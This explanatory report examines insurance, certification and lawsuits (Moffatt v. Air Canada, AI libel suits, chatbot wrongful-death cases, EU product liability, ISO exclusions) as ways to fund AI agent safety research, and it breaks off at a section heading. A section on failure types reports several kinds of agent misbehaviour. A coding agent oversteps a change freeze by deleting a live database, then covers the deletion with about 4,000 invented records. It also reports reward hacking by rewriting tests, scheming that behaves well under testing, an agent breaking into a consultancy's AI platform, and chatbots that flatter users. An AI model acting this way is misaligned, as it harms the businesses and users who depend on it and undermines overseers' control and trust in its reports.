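# Insurance and certification of AI agents as sources of funding for safety research

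## How insurance and certification could pay for AI safety work

AI agents are AI systems that take a goal in ordinary language, make a plan and carry it out through software tools, with little or no human oversight. Businesses use them to answer customers, write code and move money. An agent's mistakes can cost money, and since about 2024 a small market has grown up to deal with that risk. Insurers and startups sell policies against the losses, and certifiers test agents and vouch for the ones that pass. AI companies, universities, nonprofits and governments do most AI safety work today. If a safer agent costs less to insure and sells more easily, business customers would help pay for that work.

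### From a loss to a safety budget

The proposal relies on demand created by the losses that AI agents cause. Whoever is legally liable for a loss, or has to bear it, wants insurance or wants to see a certificate before buying an agent. The insurer or certifier sets a price or a condition, and the agent's vendor spends money to meet it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that vendors need insurance to win contracts from large companies and must adopt the safeguards insurers require to get it. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup that certifies agents and arranges insurance for them, and Trout was consulting for it.

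Businesses have already lost money through AI errors. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. A deployer, meaning a business that uses an agent in its own work or offers one to its customers, may suffer the damage directly or face a claim from someone else. It will usually recover little from the model developer, the company that trained the underlying general-purpose model. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen notes that OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Demand for insurance therefore comes largely from deployers and smaller vendors, while the people who can change how a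 model behaves work for the developer. A deployer under pressure from an insurer can add a filter, but it cannot retrain the model.

The Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance alone would not make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, because some liability has to exist first. A company that never expects to pay for harm to outsiders has little reason to insure against it.

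The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries. More than 90% expressed a need for cover against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, though their answers did not commit them to buying. In *investigating an insurance for ai startup*, Flo and Rudolf describe a month spent exploring the idea of such a company, during which they interviewed 20 customers and spoke with 15 people in insurance. They decided not to go on, though they still thought the idea promising.

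The sharpest disagreement is about whether insurers will reward safety at all. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives several commercial reasons why they should. Lower risk lets insurers charge less and attract more customers, and preventing accidents after a policy is sold saves them money on claims. Insurers also compete by offering advice on risk, and they want to attract careful clients. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point to contrary evidence from cyber insurance, which covers losses such as data breaches and ransomware. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical detail, then set most prices by a client's revenue and industry. Companies that bought better security often paid no less for insurance, so they had little reason to buy it.

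Trout replies that even crude prices rise with the amount of risky activity and so discourage too much of it. That may well be true of how fast companies deploy AI, but it does not help safety budgets much, because a price that ignores safeguards is the same whether or not a company pays for them.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses laws under which developers would choose and pay the bodies that certify them. This arrangement gives certifiers a reason to be lenient, whereas insurers lose money when they judge risks badly.

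### How a policy works

Suppose a travel company's AI agent handles a million customer conversations a year (the figures are invented). One conversation in 100,000 ends in a mistake that costs $5,000, so the company can expect ten mistakes and $50,000 of losses a year. It buys a policy with a **deductible** of $1,000, the part of each loss that the company pays itself. The insurer can then expect to pay $40,000. If it wants to keep a fifth of the **premium**, the price of the policy, as margin, it charges $50,000. The policy also has a **limit**, the most that the insurer will pay in a year, of perhaps $2 million. An **exclusion** is a kind of loss that the policy doesn't cover. For example, the insurer might refuse to pay for mistakes that began with a defect in the underlying model.

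Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a long blueprint for an AI insurance market, give a general version of this sum:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is how often one happens per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two factors adjust for how the agent works and the business it works in, since an agent that trades shares can do more damage than one that counts inventory. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. That chance is considerable for agents because three model developers account for over 80% of deployments.

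An insurer can pass part of such a loss on through **reinsurance**, which is insurance for insurers. If a faulty model update made hundreds of insured AI agents misquote prices in the same week, the reinsurer would pay a share of the claims. A **managing general agent** is a firm that designs, prices and sells policies while other insurers carry most or all of the losses. One example is Armilla AI, which sells cover for AI agents that invent facts or underperform. Syndicates at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, back the firm.

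Insurance can also lead companies to take more risk because somebody else will pay, which is called **moral hazard**. The insured travel company might let its agent approve refunds that a person used to check. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of agents, warns that full cover weakens a vendor's investment in safety. **Adverse selection** occurs when charging everybody the same price attracts the worst risks. Companies with reckless agents find the average premium a bargain, while careful companies find it too expensive and leave, so the insurer has to raise it again. A deductible limits moral hazard because the company still pays part of each loss. Adverse selection is harder to fix because the insurer has to find out which agents are careful.

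All of this assumes that the insurer knows about the agent. **Affirmative cover** explicitly includes AI losses. Under **silent cover**, an older policy may have to pay for AI losses because its wording neither includes nor excludes them. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026. Silent cover may pay for the travel company's losses after an accident, but its premium gives the company no reason to fund safety work. The insurer didn't ask about the agent or charge for it, so the premium would have been the same however safe the agent was.

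### What the money buys

Suppose the travel company can install a filter that halves its agent's mistakes, and the insurer believes the filter works. The premium falls from $50,000 to $25,000, and the company also saves $5,000 in deductibles. These savings make the filter worth up to $30,000 a year to the company.

In theory, certification gives vendors a stronger incentive to spend on safety than a discount on insurance premiums does, because a sale can be worth far more than the discount. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a test for vendors, under which a safety commitment pays only if the extra adoption it brings exceeds its expected cost per customer. A vendor that would lose a $2 million contract without a certificate can justify spending much more to get one than it could to earn any premium discount.

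The cheapest way to satisfy an insurer or a customer is to pay for existing safeguards, such as output filters, narrower permissions, better logs, and human approval of large payments. The next expense is testing, including red teaming, in which testers try to make an agent misbehave, and evaluations that measure how often it fails in normal use. Testing can reveal something new about a particular product, but it mostly applies known methods. Research addresses problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as how to tell whether a model is concealing its aims. Only spending on such problems is research funding, but the term "safety investment" can cover all three kinds of spending and obscure how little goes to research.

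Trout and colleagues want insurers to give larger discounts for stronger defences. Their example is CaMeL, a design that protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. It keeps the agent's chain of commands separate from the untrusted data, whereas ordinary filters try to spot attacks and sometimes miss them. A discount for CaMeL pays a vendor to install the result of past research, but it might also encourage somebody to invent the next such design, if the inventor can sell it.

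The inventor of a safety advance often cannot collect its full value, because competitors share the benefit without paying for the research. Economists call this kind of research a public good. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, by an author who wants liability at the centre of AI governance, concedes that liability alone does not solve this problem. By the arithmetic above, if a research advance could save 10,000 companies $30,000 each a year, it would be worth $300 million a year in total, but no single company would pay more than $30,000 a year for it.

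An insurer that covers thousands of companies against harm from AI agents might fund safety research directly. Trout compares it to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and so gains when any one house becomes harder to burn. Insurers have funded safety work before, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electricity. For AI agents, such funding is still mostly a recommendation. Trout and colleagues urge insurers to form or support a research body on risks that spread across many agents. They guess that no more than fifty people in the world work full time on the subject. They also admit that competing insurers tend not to see the value of paying for shared goods.

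### Which failures

Trout and colleagues sort agent failures into four types, including reliability, security and multi-agent failures. Reliability failures are inconsistent or plainly wrong performance, and they cite the Air Canada chatbot as an example. Security failures occur when an attacker exploits an agent's freedom and tools. In one case, an autonomous agent broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey, and within two hours could read and alter its database, including the instructions that governed the AI. Multi-agent failures arise when agents interact. In one study, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake, but they then agreed with each other instead of checking and became overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw.

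The remaining type is alignment failure, in which an agent pursues something other than what the developer or customer intended. Replit's coding agent, for example, had been told to freeze all changes but deleted a live database and made up about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. Alignment failures include reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the job, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes. They also include scheming, which means pursuing unintended aims while hiding them, for instance by behaving well whenever a test seems to be under way.

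Two further dangers go beyond everyday commercial losses. Catastrophic misuse means that people use a capable system to try to do enormous harm, for example with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Trout and colleagues discuss both, but expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for disasters that cost more than about $50 billion.

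For funding, the division between routine and severe failures matters more than the type of failure. Routine failures, such as an invented refund policy, a data leak or a wrong tool call, are frequent and limited in cost. Severe failures, such as deception, sabotage, catastrophic misuse or loss of control, are rare, and their harm could grow with the system's capability. The alignment type includes both. An insurer could learn to price deleted databases after a few dozen claims, but a model that schemes successfully produces no claims until it does serious damage, so the insurer has very little data for pricing that risk beforehand.

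### Who makes the case

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* appeared in July 2026 with 37 authors. They include staff of the insurers Generali and QBE and the broker Aon, academics from Stanford, MIT and Edinburgh, and one person each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cristian Trout of AIUC led the work. The authors disclose that three of them work for AIUC, although the author list gives that affiliation to four. Authors other than Trout do not necessarily endorse every claim, so their affiliations are weaker evidence of support for the paper than they may seem.

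AIUC has a lot to gain if insurers follow the advice of Trout and colleagues, who recommend rewarding certification, requiring regular testing and writing affirmative cover. These recommendations closely match AIUC's products. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Goldman (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million to sell standards, audits and liability cover for agents, and that its chief executive, Rune Kvist, expected a $500 billion market by 2030. AIUC-1, the company's certification standard, is one of four that Trout and colleagues compare.

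AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of American output over a decade depends on insurers doing their part, but this headline number deserves particular caution. Its staff started with an International Monetary Fund forecast of the gains from AI and assumed that those gains are proportional to an index of national readiness, which is 0.77 for the United States. They then compared the gains at 0.71 and 0.79. AIUC chose those two values, and the calculation does not measure how much insurance would change the index.

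None of this makes the argument wrong. Kvist sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety and Dattani on that of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, so they have experience with the severe failures as well as with the market. Other advocates have interests too. For example, Fathom funded Allen's CSIS paper, which recommends the licensed private verifiers that Fathom promotes.

Statements about what insurance could do are therefore weak evidence, and what buyers, vendors and insurers have done is better evidence. The first question for each case is whether anyone paid a different price or spent money on safety that they would otherwise have kept. The second is whether that money goes toward the routine failures common in insurance claims or the severe ones that grow as AI agents become more capable.

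## Lawsuits and rulings that put a price on AI failures

Insurers can price an AI failure more easily once someone has established who owes what for it. Courts sometimes establish this by awarding damages, but lawyers do so more often in private settlements. The public awards so far are few and small, though the plaintiff in one undecided case is seeking more than $100 million.

### An airline's wrong answer

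On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with a rule against applying after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

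British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Moffatt's claim was negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly making a false statement that somebody reasonably relies on and loses money by. Air Canada denied liability for its chatbot's information about bereavement fares, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

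The ruling is less significant than its fame suggests. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never submitted them, so a better-prepared company might have won on that point. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Trout and colleagues list the case among AI hallucinations, but the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have been a much simpler program. This uncertainty doesn't affect liability, since Rivers applied the same rule to chatbots and static web pages, but it makes the case weaker evidence of how modern agents fail.

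The ruling also did little for safety research. When Moffatt first complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. Correcting one answer costs little and requires no new research.

### False statements about people and companies

A person defamed by an AI model, unlike most businesses that use one, often has no contract with the developer and so can sue without facing a contractual limit on damages. Several such suits concern Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results.

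Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google after AI Overviews reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to Wolf River, none of the sources Google cited contained the claim. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025. That month Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and in June it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline. In January 2026 a judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts, deciding only where the case should be heard.

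Wolf River, the plaintiff, claims that the false statements cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, a figure Trout and colleagues treat as established. The specific lost business in its complaint comes to many hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the blog. That is unusually good evidence of loss for a defamation case, but an insurer would be unwise to record the loss as $110 million.

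Libel suits over AI output remain rare, and their results have varied. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth in American courts in June. *Defamation in the AI Age*, a review by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes how ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the answer.

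Google has had less success getting cases dismissed. In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge let the activist Robert Starbuck proceed with a suit over statements by Google's AI (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). In September, a federal judge in Chicago allowed part of a suit by James Keene, a former FBI operative, to proceed. Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he also alleges false statements continued into late September, long after he had complained. So far, the judges have decided only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true.

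A court in Munich went further and held Google responsible for an AI Overview that had confused two German publishers with companies suspected of fraud, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. The court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google is contesting the decision.

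An order of this kind penalizes repeating a particular falsehood. Google could comply by blocking summaries about the two publishers, without making its model more truthful about anyone else. Large damages for many different plaintiffs would make better models more valuable, but no court has awarded them in these cases.

### Deaths and psychological harm

Wrongful death suits against chatbot makers involve much graver harm. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She claimed negligence and product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, so a chatbot's design could count as a product defect. The parties later reached a mediated settlement, mentioned in KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy,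 Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), but its terms are not public.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive attributed its troubles to legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed potential litigation liabilities alongside its high costs and reported more than 200 creditors. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million.

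These sums limit what lawsuits can achieve. If twenty families each won $10 million, the company would owe $200 million and could not pay. A company in that position has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it owns, and after bankruptcy it has no safety budget. Liability insurance bought in advance would have given claimants another source of money and an insurer a reason to examine the product.

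OpenAI could lose far more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports 13 complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Florida had sued in June. Four of the private suits are likely to join a coordinated proceeding in California that already includes many earlier suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs in those four, says that one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Later in October, the parents of Bowen Wan sued over medical advice. They allege, in a claim no court has tested, that ChatGPT helped their daughter reduce her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to zero before she died (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*).

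Trout and colleagues think that wrongful death suits could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each, because the defendants are rich and the victims are young. This is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, these cases should matter more to developers' safety budgets than *Moffatt* does. The plaintiffs and the states complain of chatbots that flatter users, imitate emotion and encourage delusions. These behaviors come largely from training, which only the developer controls.

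The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. Part of their evidence is OpenAI's pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. This is about as close as litigation has come to addressing a developer's research budget. But the alleged wrong is deception, so a developer could avoid a similar claim by promising less research instead of doing more.

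The states also cite "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. Iowa has added a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents. These cases bring severe failures before the courts but have not yet put a price on them.

### Legal advice and hiring

Trout and colleagues also expect large losses from suits over the unauthorised practice of law, meaning legal work by somebody without a licence. They offer little evidence, citing one article about AI errors in a law firm's court filing and another about the effect of AI on licensing rules. A better example is the suit that the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life brought against OpenAI in March 2026. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer for a woman who had settled a disability claim, and helped her submit a barrage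 of filings to reopen it. The company wants more than $10 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. Its actual costs are a small fraction of that, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary losses.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is trying to hold a software vendor liable for its customers' hiring decisions. He applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring platform and alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, because employers had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Neither order decided whether the software discriminated or put a sum on the harm. If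 the theory survives to judgment, people rejected by an AI agent could sue its vendor directly, regardless of the vendor's contract with the employer.

### Who ends up paying

When a deployer's customer wins damages, the deployer pays first and may then try to recover the money from the developer. Suppose a travel company pays $60,000 a year for a model, and a defective update leads to $2 million in claims. If the developer's terms cap its liability at twelve months of fees, as OpenAI's standard terms do, the travel company can recover at most $60,000, or 3% of the loss. Standard terms usually also disclaim any promise that a model's output is accurate and rule out compensation for lost profits.

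An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's damages and legal costs. Large AI developers indemnify business customers against copyright claims, subject to conditions. Their standard indemnities don't cover claims that arise because an AI invented a refund policy or deleted a database. A customer may also have to indemnify the developer against claims over the customer's own product. Small companies mostly accept these terms, though big ones can negotiate better ones.

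Fault is also hard to prove. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes a likely dispute in which the business blames the developer's system and the developer answers that the business set up the agent badly or gave it too much access. Without detailed logs of what the agent did, it is hard to tell which is right.

In this example, the travel company could lose up to $2 million, while the developer, which could fix the model itself, risks only $60,000. Defamed strangers and bereaved families can sue the developer directly, without being limited by these contracts, which is one reason to expect more from their suits.

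The European Union is about to expand product liability for AI. Member states must apply its revised Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, and cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim.

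The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a European family in Garcia's position could use it. It also covers damage to consumers' property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it excludes claims like Moffatt's and Wolf River's. Businesses cannot claim under it, so a company whose coding agent deletes its database can still rely only on its contract.

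Under the directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer might use it for a model that concealed its aims in a way no known test could detect. Better tests would take the defence away, which would help victims but give a developer that looks only at its legal costs one less reason to pay for inventing such tests.

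### Fewer incidents per use, larger claims

Trout and colleagues try to measure whether AI is becoming safer overall, which individual cases cannot show. They use an index of incidents and an index of usage, both set to 1 for 2023. The incident index averages four series: publicly reported incidents, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on models, with spending given double weight.

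By 2025 incidents stood at 3.77 times their 2023 level and usage at 19.26 times. Over two years these figures mean annual growth of about 94% and 339%, which the authors round to 100% and 350%. Incidents per unit of use are then

3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.196

or 19.6% of the 2023 level, a fall of about 80%. Removing any one series leaves the ratio between 11.2% and 30.9%. Of the 45 versions with one or two series removed, 44 show a clear fall. The exception leaves out both public incidents and lawsuits, and so relies on company disclosures that barely exist for 2023.

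The paper warns against making much of the result. Three annual figures cannot establish a statistical trend. The incident index combines real harm with allegations in lawsuits and harm that companies prevented, for example by banning accounts. Businesses have good reasons to hide their failures, and the paper suggests that underreporting in the public database is growing. Most of the usage data comes from consumers, although the insurance is for businesses.

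A narrower comparison in the same appendix shows much less improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12%, compared with an average of about 56% a year for the combined index. Better detection may explain some of the difference, because a company that looks harder finds more violations. But the 80% figure seems to depend a good deal on dividing unlike quantities by each other.

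Even if the fall in incident frequency is accurate, it doesn't by itself make agents cheaper to insure. If the average incident cost 5.1 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, the higher cost would cancel out the fall in frequency (19.26 ÷ 3.77 ≈ 5.1).

Trout and colleagues say that the largest losses per incident appear to be rising, citing Air Canada's refund, then Wolf River's claim over lost contracts, then the wrongful death suits. The trend is plausible but weakly supported. Of these cases, only Moffatt, the Air Canada case, produced a public damages award, and that was for a routine failure. The later cases are graver, but the sums involved are demands, forecasts or confidential settlements. The largest loss would also tend to grow even if AI became no more dangerous, because more incidents give more chances of an extreme one.

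### Legal protection for certified developers

Some reformers want to use the threat of lawsuits to make developers seek certification. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Supporters now usually call these bodies independent verification organisations. As introduced, the bill offered certified developers a defence in suits over personal injury and property damage. It stalled in the state Senate's appropriations committee in May 2025.

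Such protection could be worth far more than a discount on insurance. To use invented figures, a developer that expected to lose $50 million in lawsuits could justify spending up to $25 million to qualify for a certificate that halved that loss. How much of the money reached research would depend on what the certifier required. Requiring proof that a model does not conceal its aims would create demand for methods that nobody has yet. But developers who choose their own certifier would have reason to prefer one that asked only for filters and paperwork, which would not create that demand. Victims would also bear the losses from any mistake, since the protection makes their cases harder to win.

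Certificates may help in court without a new law. Trout and colleagues hope that courts will base the duty of care on technical standards, so that a company that meets them can argue it was not negligent. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care, and evidence of proper testing might have helped it. Under the European directive, the same evidence would help much less, because a careful manufacturer is still liable for a defective product.

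## Exclusions from ordinary policies and the new AI policies

A business that owes damages for something its AI agent did will first look to its existing insurance. For many American companies that means a commercial general liability policy, which pays when the company injures people, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs such as libel. In the past, these policies did not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, gave insurers three optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI. Most insurers base their general liability policies on ISO's forms (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*), so the clauses could spread quickly.

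### The three ISO exclusions

The standard policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, slander and some copyright claims over advertisements. The broadest clause, CG 40 47, excludes generative AI claims from both parts, while CG 40 48 excludes them only from Coverage B. CG 35 08 excludes generative AI claims for bodily injury and property damage from a separate ISO form, which insures companies against harm from their products and finished work.

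Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for American independent insurance agents, gives the clauses' definition of generative AI, which is a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data and able "to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. An agent built on a language model clearly fits, because it works by producing text and code. Other systems are harder to classify. Lyons illustrates insurers' fears with a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole defective production run, causing thousands of identical claims. That system only sorts parts, so a court might have to decide whether "pass" counts as a response.

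If a company's agent falsely tells customers that a competitor is under criminal investigation, the competitor's libel claim falls under Coverage B, so either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would exclude it. If the agent gives dangerous instructions and a customer is hurt, only CG 40 47 would exclude the claim. Neither clause would have made much difference to Air Canada, because Moffatt lost only money and general liability policies mostly don't cover purely financial losses. Companies insure against those losses with errors and omissions policies, called professional indemnity in Britain. The ISO clauses therefore don't change coverage for many routine agent failures, such as invented refund policies.

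### How far "arising out of" reaches

All three clauses exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. If they said "caused by", an insurer would have to show that the AI was the cause. Crawford (2026) writes in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that courts read "arising out of" as requiring a causal connection but not direct causation. Suppose a warehouse manager asks a chatbot for a loading plan and changes half of it, and an overloaded shelf later falls on a visitor. The manager's changes may be mostly to blame, but the chatbot's plan is still part of the chain of events. Crawford's own example is an email program that suggests a reply with a costly typo, which a person then sends without proofreading.

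Courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* notes that courts have found coverage where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If only some of the allegations in a lawsuit fall under an exclusion, the insurer generally still has to defend the whole suit. Courts may reject a reading of an exclusion so broad that the policy covers almost nothing, and the argument against such a reading gets stronger as AI spreads through ordinary office software.

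Crawford and Policyholder Pulse both write for policyholders, so they are likely to stress the ways around an exclusion. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin says in a Claims Journal article, republished by Carrier Management, that no leading case has yet settled the matter. Until one does, a company whose policy has a clause like CG 40 47 can't be sure what coverage it has lost.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

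The insurer W.R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an exclusion it calls "absolute". Berkley wrote it for errors and omissions policies, directors and officers policies (which cover claims against a company's leaders), and fiduciary liability policies (which cover people who manage benefit plans). Its definition of AI includes "any machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. Read literally, the definition covers spam filters and credit-scoring systems, which companies used long before ChatGPT.

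The exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", so a supplier's AI might be enough to trigger it. It also removes cover for claims over a company's statements about AI, alleged breaches of AI laws, and demands that the company investigate AI risks. Hamilton, another insurer, limits its exclusion to generative AI but applies it to claims "in any way involving" the technology.

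Berkley's clause could matter more for AI agents than ISO's, because it applies to errors and omissions policies, which pay for financial mistakes. If the travel company in the earlier example had such a policy with Berkley's exclusion, it would probably not be covered when its agent misquoted a fare.

These exclusions apply however safe the AI is, so a company that tests its agent every week loses the same cover as one that has never tested it. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that Insuraviews, a firm that analyses insurers' regulatory filings, expects some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and can audit. Such a condition would give companies a reason to pay for logs and record-keeping, though not obviously for more ambitious safety work.

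### How many insurers use the exclusions

Insurers want the option to exclude AI, but how often they use it is unclear. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but notes that not all of them have put them into effect. An insurer may file a clause with state regulators to have it ready, or to use it only on its riskiest clients. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO clauses, told Claims Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

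*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force in August. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported the clauses on thousands of general liability policies. That is a small number in a country with millions of businesses, and far short of the forecast by George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance firm Testudo, that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells cover to companies that have lost theirs, so Lewin-Smith had a reason to expect many exclusions.

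The filings also show that insurers are most worried about umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a loss has used up an ordinary policy. Insuraviews looked at more than 40,000 forms of all kinds filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026, and about 40% of the generative AI exclusions among them were for these policies. Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI filings. Regulators had approved more than 41% and rejected less than 1%. If insurers keep excluding AI from umbrella and excess policies first, companies will lose cover for their largest AI losses before smaller ones.

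### What insurers know about the AI they already cover

An ordinary policy may well pay for a loss involving AI if it has no AI exclusion. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* says that employment practices insurance might cover claims over a discriminatory hiring tool, and that cyber or property insurance might cover the failure of an AI logistics platform. Some insurers are content to cover AI this way. Chubb tells its clients to treat AI as a multiplier of risks they already insure, since a chatbot that leaks personal information has still caused a privacy incident.

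Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is silent, but their group is led by AIUC, which sells policies that cover AI agents explicitly. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) offers less precise support, reporting in September that most insurers' wording was still silent on AI.

A survey of the London market shows that insurers know little about this exposure. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's, wrote 65 scenarios in which AI causes a loss and asked its members about them in mid-2025. The association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) reports 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Only four scenarios drew enough answers to analyse.

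Respondents were most concerned about professionals who give clients bad advice because of an AI error. They rated this scenario just under 11 out of 25 for overall impact, which is the plausibility of a loss multiplied by its possible size. Everyone who answered on it believed that clients were already using AI in this way in at least a few cases, and 58% thought a loss might reach the policy's full limit. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, so 58% is about 11 people.

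The survey cannot show how many policies would pay, because the Lloyd's Market Association told respondents to assume that the loss was covered. Its most useful finding is that many underwriters found the questions hard to answer, because insurers collect little information on how clients use AI and have few claims to learn from. An underwriter who doesn't know whether a client uses AI can hardly charge that client less for using it safely. Despite the lack of information, 89% of those who answered on professional advice considered their clients' safety procedures adequate, while a third did not know whether clients tested their AI properly.

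Policies that don't mention AI also hide accumulation risk. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes unmodelled risk concentrated around a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An insurer with 10,000 clients that has never asked which models they use cannot tell whether one faulty update would affect 50 of them or 5,000.

### Policies that name AI

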